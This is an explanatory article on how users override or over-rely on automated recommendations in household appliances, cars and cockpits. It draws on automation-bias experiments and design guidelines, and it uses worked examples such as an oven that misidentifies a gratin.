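# User override of automated recommendations in consumer and safety-critical devices

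## Devices that advise, devices that act, and what it means to overrule them

Many household and safety devices now take a measurement, draw a conclusion from it, and either recommend an action or carry it out. A smart thermostat turns the heating down because its sensor detects no movement, an insulin pump changes a dose because a sensor under the skin shows glucose rising, and a car brakes because its camera and radar detect an obstacle. All such devices are sometimes wrong, and the user can sometimes tell. An override is a user action that replaces the device's recommendation or action in one instance but leaves the function on. Researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s, at first for professional operators, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

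An oven with a temperature probe turns off the heat when the food is ready. Suppose it displays "done", but the cook cuts into the chicken and finds raw meat. Pressing a button for ten more minutes is an override. Permanently disabling the automatic shut-off in the settings is switching off, which also removes the correct outputs the oven would have given on other evenings. If the oven has no button for extra time, the cook may enter a weight heavier than the bird's real one to get a longer programme. This is a workaround, which means getting a different result by giving the device false input, or by blocking its sensor, because no suitable override exists. It cooks the chicken, but anything else the oven computes from the weight will also be wrong.

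### From sensor to action

The probe measures the chicken's temperature, and a program uses that reading to estimate how far the chicken has cooked. Based on the estimate, the device recommends taking the chicken out, then acts on the recommendation by cutting the heat. The estimate may rest on a fixed rule, such as a threshold temperature set by the manufacturer, or on a machine-learning model trained on photographs to recognize cooked food. Only the machine-learning model counts as AI, but the threshold can be just as wrong.

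Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide automation along nearly the same lines: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They propose using the model to decide which functions to automate and how far, and the level of automation can differ between steps. An oven can measure and estimate automatically but change the heat only when somebody presses a button. They also point out that automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work. The owner of an automatic oven, for example, probably no longer watches the food and may watch the display instead.

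A user can step in at any point along this chain, but it is better to do so where the fault is. If the tip of the probe is touching the roasting tin, moving it corrects every later step. If the probe is fine but someone has chosen the fish programme, the cook needs to change the programme. Rejecting the recommendation or restarting the heat deals only with the result, and the same mistake may recur. *Automation*, a chapter of design rules that the US Federal Aviation Administration issued in 2003, calls for a way to check both the setup and the input data. Automation failures often begin as setup errors, and the user has to be able to tell a bad setting from a bad reading.

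### Four designs

How a user overrides a device depends on how much the device does without the user. Some devices only give advice, and overruling them requires no mechanism because the user does the work. A cook advised to take the chicken out can leave it in. Other devices prepare an action and wait for approval, which the user refuses by not pressing the button. Both kinds are advisory, since nothing happens until the user acts. A third kind acts unless the user cancels. This is an acting device with a veto, and a user who is asleep or distracted has in effect agreed to whatever it does. A fourth kind takes action that the user cannot stop. An airbag, for example, inflates within a fraction of a second of impact, before a driver could decide whether it should.

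The usual ranking of such designs goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank's review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators. Their levels of automation became a ten-step scale that later writers have repeated with small changes. In the version the FAA printed, reversed to run from low to high, the steps match the four designs as follows.

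| Level | What the system does | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None: the user works alone |
| 2–4 | Lists all the options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion | Advice only |
| 5 | Acts once the user approves | Action after approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Action unless cancelled |
| 7–9 | Acts first and informs the user afterwards: always, on request, or only when the system's own logic calls for it | Depends on whether the user can interrupt |
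| 10 | Acts with no human intervention | Action that the user cannot stop |

Above level 6, the scale ranks systems largely by what information they give the user and does not specify whether the user can interrupt an action already under way. A car that brakes without asking sits at level 7 or higher even if pressing the accelerator cancels the braking. For the study of overrides, whether the driver can cancel the braking matters more than whether the car reports it. "Action unless cancelled" therefore has to include devices whose action the user can halt after it has begun.

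FAA says the user should be in command, because the user is responsible for the task and automation can fail. Automation should therefore not block a user's action without offering a way to override the block. FAA allows an exception when the user has too little time to decide, and this covers the airbag. Under another FAA rule, however, automation should at most make suggestions where uncertainty and risk are greater. The two rules conflict in a car crash, which is among the greatest risks in daily life and is over in a moment. The exception for time has to take priority there, because an airbag that only recommended deployment would be useless. It does not extend to an oven that might undercook a chicken, because the cook has time to decide. FAA was also writing for trained staff, whose employers can teach them when to question a system, whereas an oven's user gets only a leaflet.

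### Relying too much and relying too little

The ability to override a device helps little if the user fails to use it at the right moment. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe the two errors it usually leads to. In a commission error, the user follows a wrong recommendation, as when the cook serves undercooked chicken because the display reads "done". In an omission error, the user misses a problem because the device did not report it, as when the probe fails, no chime sounds, and dinner burns while the cook reads in the next room. The oven's failure to warn or act when something is wrong is called a miss, while the cook's omission error is taking the oven's silence as a sign that all was well.

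FAA defines commission errors more broadly, counting any acceptance of an automated decision without cross-checking, even where nothing contradicts it. This standard is hard to meet because nobody cross-checks every output, and a device that required it would save no work. FAA acknowledges that relying on a simple rule of thumb, such as "trust the display", is usually the best strategy, but says it leads to errors in conditions where the rule no longer works. It expects early training to reduce commission errors among new users, but considers it less likely to reduce omission errors or experts' errors. Laboratory experiments have measured how often people make commission and omission errors.

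The bias can also occur with software that doesn't use AI. Kahn and colleagues give the example of a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. Those who relied on the system found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters had turned to theft than that the software was wrong. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who blames management for this, so it is debatable how far it was a bias in individual users.

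People can also rely on automation too little. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called this neglect or underuse "disuse" and named false alarms, which are warnings or interventions when nothing is wrong, as a common cause. They traced many false alarms to designers who balance them against misses without considering the base rate, which is how often the condition occurs.

When the base rate of danger is low, even a detector that is excellent by most standards can give mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 99 of every 100 real dangers and sounds falsely on 1 of every 100 safe days, and danger comes on one day in a thousand. Over a thousand days, it will produce about one true alarm and ten false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms will be real. Its owner will learn from experience to treat the alarms as meaningless. The FAA calls this the "cry-wolf" phenomenon and notes that users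 respond by ignoring alarms, mistrusting them or turning them off. A less sensitive setting would reduce false alarms but miss more real dangers.

Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effect on human performance. Such automation can lead to overreliance as well as disuse. The oven whose owner has to enter a false weight for a chicken is arguably a minor example of abuse.

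### When an override helps

The device can be right or wrong, and the user can follow it or overrule it, which gives four outcomes.

| | The user follows | The user overrules |
|---|---|---|
| **The device is right** | Correct result | Wrong override |
| **The device is wrong** | Commission error | Error corrected |

If a device's silence counts as an output meaning "nothing to do", omission errors and commission errors are both cases of a user following a wrong output. Adding an override lets users reject some wrong outputs they would otherwise have followed, which is its purpose, but they will also reject some correct ones.

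Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often each happens and how serious its consequences are. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. They compared the expected value of each option, using the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the values assigned to right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. The simpler test below applies the same reasoning to a person who supervises the machine instead of replacing it. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

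Let p be the device's error rate. Let h be the chance that the user overrules the device when it is wrong, and f the chance that the user overrules it when it is right. Cw is the cost of letting an error stand, and Co the cost of a wrong override. Assume that overruling an error repairs it fully. With no override available, the average cost per use is p·Cw. With one, the errors that the user fails to catch cost p·(1 − h)·Cw, and the wrong overrides add (1 − p)·f·Co. The override lowers the total when

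p·h·Cw > (1 − p)·f·Co

Suppose the device errs 5% of the time (p = 0.05), and the user catches 60% of the errors (h = 0.6) but also overrules 10% of the correct outputs (f = 0.1). If an uncorrected error and a wrong override are equally harmful, the left side is 0.030 and the right side 0.095, so overriding does more harm than good. This user is six times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one, but right outputs are nineteen times as common, so about three in four of the overrides are mistakes, as with false alarms. If an uncorrected error is five times as harmful as a wrong override, the left side rises to 0.150 while the right side stays at 0.095, and overriding helps. The two sides are equal when an uncorrected error is about 3.2 times as harmful as a wrong override.

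A more accurate device makes the override harder to justify. At p = 0.01, if the user's performance is unchanged, an uncorrected error would have to be 16.5 times as harmful as a wrong override to justify the override.

The consequences of a mistake can also depend on the direction of the override, even on one device. If the oven stops early and the cook adds ten minutes, a wrong override means dry meat and an uncorrected error may mean food poisoning, so the test strongly favours the cook's override. If the cook takes the chicken out because it looks ready while the oven is still running, a wrong override may mean food poisoning, and an uncorrected error means dry meat. A designer could reasonably let the cook add time with a single press but show a warning before the cook ends the cooking early.

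Both h and f can change for the same user. MITRE, a US research organisation, cites a 1976 analysis by Curry and Gai that splits the response to a system failure into detecting it, identifying it and correcting it. If a user has a 0.9 chance of detecting a failure, a 0.8 chance of identifying it once detected and a 0.83 chance of correcting it once identified, h is about 0.6. A user who notices nine failures in ten would therefore still leave about four in ten uncorrected. Automation bias lowers h, and a history of false alarms is likely to raise f. A bigger, easier-to-reach button probably raises both. Raising h alone requires something that helps the user tell a right output from a wrong one, such as the probe's actual reading next to the word "done".

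The test presumes that the device can be right or wrong independently of what the user wants, as a smoke alarm or a brake can. How brown toast should be depends on the user's taste, so a wrong override is hardly possible and the case for giving the user the final say needs no calculation.

The same inequality covers switching the device off, which is the extreme case where the user overrules every output and h and f both equal 1. Even if the user, working alone, would avoid every error the device would have made, switching off a device with a 5% error rate is worthwhile only if each error does more than nineteen times as much harm as losing a correct output.

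## Experiments on people whose automated aid is wrong

Psychologists give people an aid that makes errors and count how often they follow it. They use the counts to estimate h, the chance that a user overrules a device when it is wrong, and f, the chance that a user overrules it when it is right. Early experiments used flight simulators and simple programmed aids. Most recent ones use AI, or suggestions that the experimenters present as AI.

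### The engine fire and the missed gauges

Around 1990, US accident investigators named the misuse of checklists as a factor in several aircraft accidents. One proposed solution was an electronic checklist that tracks skipped items. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, warned that this could solve some problems and create others, and they tested pilots in a simulated engine emergency. According to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist followed its wrong advice to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

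For the automated checklist, h was therefore only 0.25. A quarter of the pilots with a traditional checklist also chose the wrong engine, so the emergency was evidently confusing even without bad advice. The advice therefore accounts for about 50 percentage points of the 75% error rate with the automated checklist. One simulation of one emergency can't establish a general rate, but it gave later researchers a reason to look for the effect elsewhere.

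*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) describes pilots in later simulations who justified shutting down an engine by recalling several fire indicators that had not been present. A user's account of why they trusted a device may therefore be poor evidence of what the device displayed.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students tracked a moving circle with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. For half of them, a message panel announced these events and recommended a response.

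The panel was an ordinary program, not AI, and it was wrong on 12 of the 100 events. Six times it gave no message when it should have, and six times it recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told the students that the panel was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Events | What the panel did | Average correct with the panel | Average correct without it |
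|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | Gave the right message | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 | Gave no message | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 | Gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6.0 (by subtraction) |
| 100 | All events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the automated panel missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the panel also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one followed none of the six, and almost a quarter followed all of them.

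Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the gap in performance as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. Overall, though, the students did better with the panel. They gave about six fewer correct responses on the twelve events where it was wrong, but eleven more on the other 88. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on which events matter, because shutting down a working engine outweighs answering a few more routine prompts.

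The same figures allow a rough estimate of what human supervision added. A student who obeyed every message and did nothing in its absence would have scored 88. The real students averaged 88.7, so even with perfectly accurate gauges, their supervision added less than one event in a hundred. They corrected 5.6 of the panel's 12 errors (h of about 0.47) but lost 5 of the 88 events it had right (f of about 0.06). Some of those five losses were probably lapses of attention rather than decisions to overrule the panel, so 0.06 may be too high for f.

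Excessive faith in the panel doesn't fully explain this. On average the students underestimated its accuracy, thinking its announcements and instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. However, students who felt the panel had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two errors that these counts combine. In "weak" automation bias, people follow the device without checking readily available evidence. In "strong" automation bias, they see the contradictory evidence and follow the device anyway. Displaying the oven probe's reading can help with the weak form, but it does little for a cook who reads the temperature and still trusts the oven.

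### Pathologists with an AI adviser

Professionals doing their own work might do better than students in a simulator, who have little skill of their own. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this number because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Direct DNA sequencing, for example, requires about 25% tumour cells.

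The participants first judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images with predictions from a neural network, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of the 25% threshold.

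Of 560 estimates made with the AI, 67 crossed the threshold to agree with it. In 29 of these the change corrected a mistake, and in 38 it replaced a correct first judgement with a wrong one. The researchers report those 38 cases as a 7% "automation bias rate". That rate is a share of all estimates, not of the AI's errors, so it does not give h. Calculating h would require knowing how often the AI was wrong about an image that the pathologist had first judged correctly.

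The experiment also had no group that repeated the task without the AI. A pathologist who says 23% one day may well say 27% two weeks later, so some of the 67 changes might have happened anyway.

On average, the AI helped. The typical distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without a countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. So a device can make people's answers more accurate on average while moving slightly more of them across an important threshold in the wrong direction than in the right one. The same could happen with any device whose reading is used to make a yes-or-no decision.

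Wrong advice reversed a correct judgement 19 times in 280 both with and without the countdown. The resulting errors looked larger under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4), but Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference statistically, and with so few cases and so wide a spread it could easily be due to chance. The evidence that people relied on the AI more when hurried is firmer. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully). Mosier reports something similar in pilots, who checked less information under time pressure and diagnosed faults less accurately.

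The pathologists gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.74 in their final answer when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this gap would appear even if they had no skill at spotting bad advice, because a second look at a badly misjudged image tends to produce an estimate nearer the truth, and so nearer to a good prediction. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, which protects them from its errors (a higher h) but may also lead them to reject good advice (a higher f).

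### Moving the threshold without improving the judgement

Signal detection theory distinguishes how well people judge from how readily they say yes. For example, when a cook decides by eye whether a chicken is cooked, her sensitivity is how well she can tell cooked meat from raw, and her decision threshold is how much evidence she wants before she calls it cooked. If she lowers the threshold, she will overcook fewer chickens but serve more raw ones, even though her sensitivity has not changed.

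Both quantities come from two rates. H is the share of cooked chickens that she calls cooked, and F is the share of raw chickens that she calls cooked. The function Z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) are then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

In an invented example, the cook's H is 69% and her F is 31%, so d′ is about 1 and c is 0, which is neutral. If H rises to 84% and F to 50%, d′ is still about 1, but c falls to −0.5. If half of the chickens are cooked, her accuracy falls only from 69% to 67%, but she passes half of the raw chickens instead of about a third.

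Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for this kind of shift in 290 members of the public, who judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some participants had no help. Others saw recommendations pre-generated with GPT-4 and set to be right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A final group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

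Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the threshold did. It was lower than in the group without help by 0.19 for people given a plain recommendation, 0.34 for those given a recommendation and an explanation, and 0.21 for those given a recommendation and exploration tools. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as people without help, and took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given a plain recommendation.

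Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but the term is debatable. The starting threshold was about 1.16, far on the cautious side of neutral, so the recommendations made people less biased in the technical sense. Whether the shift is bad depends on the harm each kind of error does. It would be worrying in their example of a forensic analyst who identifies suspects, because a lower threshold means more false accusations. It might be welcome in someone who too often overlooks a real danger.

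They also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. The "experts" were members of the public who knew more about this kind of puzzle, not professionals. Their knowledge was associated with higher sensitivity but had no effect on the threshold. This suggests that knowing a subject doesn't protect people from a recommendation's influence, although a direct test would have to compare the size of the shift in the two groups.

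The same arithmetic applies to overruling a device, with h replacing H and f replacing F. As users grow more suspicious, their threshold shifts, which raises both h and f, but only better sensitivity widens the gap between them.

### Warnings, explanations and easier corrections

Skitka tested whether several forms of warning that the device can be wrong would reduce errors. In a second experiment, 144 students did the flight task alone or in pairs, again with six missing messages and six wrong instructions. Half of them saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. Neither this prompt nor a second crew member who helped watch the gauges had any effect on either kind of error.

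Training worked somewhat better. Students with ordinary training followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions on average. Those told that they *must* check every instruction followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Students who learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them, followed 2.59, which raises h for wrong instructions from 0.36 to 0.57. None of the training reduced omission errors, which fits the FAA's expectation that these are harder to train away. A missing instruction, unlike a wrong one, gives the user no cue to check anything.

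Skitka counted how often students accepted wrong instructions but not how often they rejected right ones, so the results do not show whether the training improved their judgement or only made them more suspicious. The difference is large for a device that is nearly always right, because users who are only more suspicious could reject many correct instructions.

Explanations did not reliably help users in these experiments. Benk and Miller's participants had the lowest threshold when the recommendation came with an explanation, but they were no more accurate. The pathologists also saw explanations, which were example images and markings on the cells that the network had detected, and still made 38 harmful reversals. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have made the problem worse by increasing trust. An explanation that users cannot check may only make the device seem more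 competent and make users less careful.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured both wrong acceptances and wrong overrides in 2,784 people. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for greenhouse gas emissions, and judged whether each figure was right. The researchers labelled the suggestions "AI" but wrote them by hand to control the errors. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, and others also had to enter the right one.

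The extra typing led people to make fewer corrections. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy did not fall. In a simple comparison, it was slightly higher with the extra typing (68%) than without it (66%). People seem to have raised their threshold for making a correction, as they might if an override button were hard to reach.

Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate. This does not establish that a device should encourage scepticism, because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong. Scepticism helps when an aid is wrong more often than not, but with a device that is wrong one time in twenty, it could easily make people less accurate.

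Users caught far more errors when the suggestions were easy to verify. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A single value of h for "the user" hides this variation. A cook can see that the oven has burned the food, but may have no way of noticing that its program used the wrong starting temperature.

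Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, but this made no meaningful difference. A sense of responsibility may matter more than a small payment. According to Mosier, pilots who felt more accountable for how they used automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, so it may simply be that careful pilots are the ones who feel accountable.

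Much of this work concerns people who follow automated aids too readily, but Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even when it outperformed human judgement. Beck and colleagues saw no such effect when they made the first three suggestions wrong for half of their participants, possibly because those participants did not notice the errors.

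In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output, even slightly. This is a reason to allow small corrections on household devices, since an owner who can adjust the result has less reason to switch the function off. But people who are willing to use a device may not be good at correcting it. A narrow limit on adjustment reduces the damage from a wrong override, but it also prevents the user from repairing a large error, such as when an oven allows two extra minutes for a chicken that needs twenty.

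### From the laboratory to the kitchen and the car

These tasks resemble using a real device in some important ways. People had another source of evidence, the aid was often right, and in the flight simulator they had to do another task at the same time. A driver who watches the road while an assistance system monitors the speed is in much the same position as a student who follows a circle while a panel monitors the gauges.

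The error rates are harder to transfer. Skitka's panel was wrong on 12% of events, Benk and Miller's recommendations on 30%, and Beck's suggestions on more than half of the tables that counted. Many household devices go wrong far less often, so their owners get less practice at catching errors and may have stopped checking by the time one occurs. Laboratory values of h could well be too high for these owners.

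Participants in these experiments also used the device only briefly. Skitka's students completed eight short flights in a little over an hour, and Benk and Miller's participants took about 35 minutes. Over several years, an owner may learn that the oven always runs hot, which improves sensitivity, or may come to trust it so much that they stop checking. The stakes were low too. Students lost nothing for a wrong answer, and we can infer little from a missed £0.75 about how people behave when the food could make their family ill.

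The largest difference between these experiments and real device use is bodily sensation, which probably favours the user. Participants could compare the advice only with other information on the screen, whereas the owner of a device can often feel that the room is cold or smell something burning. Mosier notes that smoke and sounds often give pilots critical help in diagnosing faults in electronic systems, and that agreement among all the instruments during a landing is no use if a truck has stalled on the runway. Because such evidence does not depend on the device's own sensor, it can expose an error that rechecking the display would miss.

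## Household appliances that choose settings for the user

Many ovens and tumble dryers now choose a programme automatically, and the owner can override the choice before, during or after the run. Owners can usually tell when the result is wrong, and most mistakes have minor consequences, though undercooked chicken can cause food poisoning.

### How the appliance arrives at a programme

In an oven with food recognition, a camera photographs the dish and an image classifier, a model trained on labelled pictures, estimates what it is. The oven then proposes a programme, usually a type of heating, a temperature and a time. The recognition uses AI, but the oven can then look up the temperature for "lasagne" in a fixed table. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Bespoke Oven, AI Camera Recognizes Food and Cooks Automatically* reported in 2023 that Samsung was adding food recognition to an existing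 oven through a software update.

Recognition can fail, and manufacturers allow for this in different ways. Samsung tells owners, in a manual hosted by ManualsArea, that the camera may not recognise some dishes and to use the guided cooking functions when this happens. According to the product page *Gourmet AI*, SKS's oven identifies the food and suggests ten recipes. A longer list is more likely to include a suitable recipe, but it takes the cook longer to read.

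Other sensors work during cooking. The manual for Bosch's *Combi steam oven HSG938E.1* describes a browning sensor that monitors the food through the camera and stops the oven when the surface reaches the shade the user chose. iF Design's *Bosch Serie 8 Accentline Built In Oven* describes the browning sensor in a Bosch Series 8 oven as AI-based. The meat probe in the HSG938E.1 follows a simple rule and stops the heat when the meat reaches a set core temperature.

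Washing machines and dryers mostly measure laundry indirectly. A washing machine typically estimates the load from the effort the motor needs to turn the drum, or from how much water the clothes soak up. A turbidity sensor shines light through the water to measure how cloudy it is, and a rule may then lengthen the wash or add a rinse. Many dryers have two metal strips in the drum. Damp cloth that touches both conducts a small current, and the dryer stops when the current falls far enough. A duvet may be dry where it touches the strips but still wet in the middle, which the user can check by squeezing it. None of these methods requires AI, although a manufacturer can use a trained model to combine the readings.

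### What two current ovens let the user change

The Bosch oven ships with its camera and food recognition turned off. Once the owner turns them on and connects the oven to the internet, recognition runs after the door closes, and the user can cancel it by swiping across the display. The display shows suggested dishes or settings, and the user picks one, adjusts it if necessary and presses start. The oven does not heat until then, so for this function it is an advisory device.

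How much the user can adjust depends on the dish. For some dishes, a Bosch oven fixes the type of heating and the user chooses the temperature and time. For others, the oven presets all three and the user enters the weight, the thickness or how well done the food should be. The oven accepts weights only within a set range, which also limits how much a cook can change the programme by entering a false weight.

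During the first set-up of LG's WCEU6439X wall oven, the owner chooses whether to turn on the camera and, if so, whether to turn on menu recommendations, according to the manual (LG, 2026). The oven's browning alarm notifies the user when browning begins. Bosch's browning sensor ends the cooking by itself, so the two features give different results when the cook has left the kitchen.

| | Bosch HSG938E.1 | LG WCEU6439X |
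|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Turn recognition on or off, choose another suggestion or cancel recognition, adjust some settings | Turn the camera, menu recommendations and browning alarm on or off |
| During the run | Change the temperature and time in steam modes, or the target temperature of the meat probe | Respond to the browning alarm |
| Afterwards | Choose new settings and restart | Correct an oven that runs too hot or too cold |
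| What the oven keeps | Up to 30 favourites, which the user saves by hand | The temperature correction, until the user changes it or resets the oven |

LG's temperature correction applies to the whole oven, so it is better suited to a persistent fault than to one burnt pizza. LG advises owners to use the oven for a few weeks before changing the correction, and to start with an adjustment of 15 °F (8 °C).

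The LG oven can also change a setting that the user has entered. When "Convection Auto Conversion" is on, the oven subtracts a fixed 25 °F from the temperature entered for convection baking, so 350 °F becomes 325 °F on the display after preheating. This helps people who follow recipes written for conventional ovens, but a cook who has already subtracted 25 °F will end up 50 °F below the recipe unless she notices the display. She can enter a higher temperature that day, or turn the conversion off if she always converts recipes herself.

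### When the oven mistakes a gratin for a lasagne

Suppose a cook puts a raw potato gratin in the Bosch oven. The camera detects a rectangular dish covered in cheese, and the oven suggests lasagne. If the cook reads the suggestion, she can choose gratin instead, which takes a few seconds.

If an oven mistakes a potato dish for lasagne and the user presses start without reading the suggestion, the mistake affects the later steps too. Bosch offers browning control for lasagne, so the oven may stop when the cheese is golden but the potatoes underneath are still hard. The sensor has measured the surface correctly, but surface colour is a poor guide to whether this dish is ready.

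Bosch says that users can change the temperature and cooking time at any time in the steam modes, but that preset dishes allow only certain adjustments. A cook who notices "lasagne" on the display after twenty minutes may therefore have to stop the programme and set the oven herself. If she changes the type of heating, the other settings reset and she has to enter them again.

Checking the food can also interfere with the automation. The browning sensor takes a first photograph at the start, and Bosch tells users not to move the dish after that. A separate baking sensor stops working if the user opens the door about five minutes after the start. Frequent checking is therefore more likely to interrupt the function, but checking less makes it harder to catch the oven's errors. A cook who finds at the end that the potatoes are still hard can restart the oven, but restarting would not rescue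 an overcooked dish.

A designer could handle the mistaken suggestion in three ways:

- **Propose and wait.** The oven stays cold until the cook presses start. If she forgets, dinner is late, but the oven has not cooked the gratin as a lasagne.
- **Start unless cancelled.** The oven counts down and then runs the lasagne programme. The cook saves one press but has to be in the room to cancel a wrong suggestion.
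- **Start, with time and temperature editable.** The oven begins with the lasagne settings, and the cook can change the numbers throughout. This repairs a time that is too short, but may leave her with the wrong type of heating.

An oven that identifies the dish and chooses the settings saves the cook little time by starting without a button press. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the oven misidentifies one dish in twenty, an uncaught mistake wastes 30 minutes of the cook's time, and pressing start takes three seconds. Waiting for the press saves time on average if it raises the cook's chance of catching a mistake by more than about 3 percentage points, because 1/20 × 0.033 × 1,800 seconds is about three seconds. The chance may rise by less than that if the cook presses start by habit, so the display should show the name of the dish next to the button.

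The risk of fire is a stronger reason for an oven to wait for the user before heating. People close oven doors after cleaning or putting a tray away, and Bosch warns that combustible objects left inside can catch fire. The best design is probably an oven that waits, then lets the user change the time and temperature. A washing machine that adds a rinse because the water is cloudy has less reason to wait, since a wrong guess wastes only some water and time.

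### Design guidance and the evidence behind it

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed general advice. It condenses 168 recommendations from companies, articles and research papers into 18 guidelines, three of which directly concern overriding. Users should be able to dismiss an unwanted service easily, correct it easily when it is wrong, and control overall what it monitors and how it behaves. On the Bosch oven, these correspond to swiping the suggestion away, choosing "gratin" instead, and turning recognition off in the settings.

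In an early test of the guidelines, several evaluators on the research team counted changes to settings as examples of correction, so the researchers added the word "global" to the guideline on overall control. Appliance owners could make the same mistake. If the only control they can find is in the settings menu, they may switch recognition off permanently because of one bad suggestion.

The main test involved 49 people who worked in or studied the design of computer interfaces. Each looked for places where an AI feature in a familiar product followed or broke the guidelines. Across 20 products, they found 313 cases where a feature followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. Global control was one of the guidelines that participants found relevant but products often broke. Participants also rated how clear each guideline was, and the researchers reworded the confusing ones.

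This test shows that designers can understand the guidelines and recognise them in products. It did not compare products that follow the guidelines with ones that do not, so it can't show that easier correction leads to better results. The products included music recommenders, email and voice assistants, but no kitchen or laundry appliances. Participants found the fewest examples in photo organisers, activity trackers and voice assistants. These products depend on images, sensors or speech, so an oven with a camera is more like them than like email.

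For *Is Smart Home a Necessity or a Fantasy for the Mainstream User?*, Coskun, Kaner and Bostan (2018) interviewed 20 people in Istanbul about household appliances. All were fairly open to new technology and from the upper socio-economic groups. When participants could choose only one smart feature for each appliance, autonomy was the most popular, but it also raised the most concerns. Participants wanted to be informed of an appliance's decisions and to be able to overrule them. One said they would let the stove take care of things after it had made good decisions for a couple of months.

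The interviews also suggest why one level of automation won't suit everybody. Fourteen participants found washing machine cycles confusing and wanted a machine that detected the fabric and chose the setting. But several housewives saw cooking as theirs and did not want an oven to take it over, although some would welcome help with an unfamiliar recipe or after a tiring day.

Coskun and colleagues recommend "flexible autonomy", which lets the user choose how much the appliance does each time. In their pasta example, a fully autonomous stove turns off the heat after seven minutes and notifies the user. With partial autonomy it only sends a reminder, and with none the user does everything. This goes further than an override because the cook can choose a reminder before anything goes wrong. It also adds a decision to a job that automation was supposed to simplify, so the appliance would need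 a sensible default.

An appliance could instead vary its behaviour according to the confidence of its predictions. In *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants*, Chiang, Chou and colleagues (2020) tested this idea with 20 people aged 20 to 33 in a laboratory furnished as a living room. Each participant acted out 12 scenes in which a supposed AI assistant predicted which appliance they wanted and turned it on, sometimes wrongly or late. The researchers secretly controlled the appliances. In some scenes the assistant announced its confidence, for example "80%" or "low".

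Most participants wanted the assistant to act without asking when its confidence was high, but to ask first when its confidence was low or the action was risky, such as turning on gas. Mistakes made with high confidence annoyed them most, and they readily forgave those made with low confidence. Some also accepted the television coming on when they had wanted the light, because they might have turned the television on next.

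An oven could show one suggested dish when its classifier is nearly certain and several when it is not. This works only if the classifier's stated confidence is accurate. If the oven is right only 60% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, its display will encourage cooks to accept mistakes. Even an accurate 95% is not a good reason to start heating without being asked, because the oven can identify the dish correctly and still miss a plastic tray underneath it.

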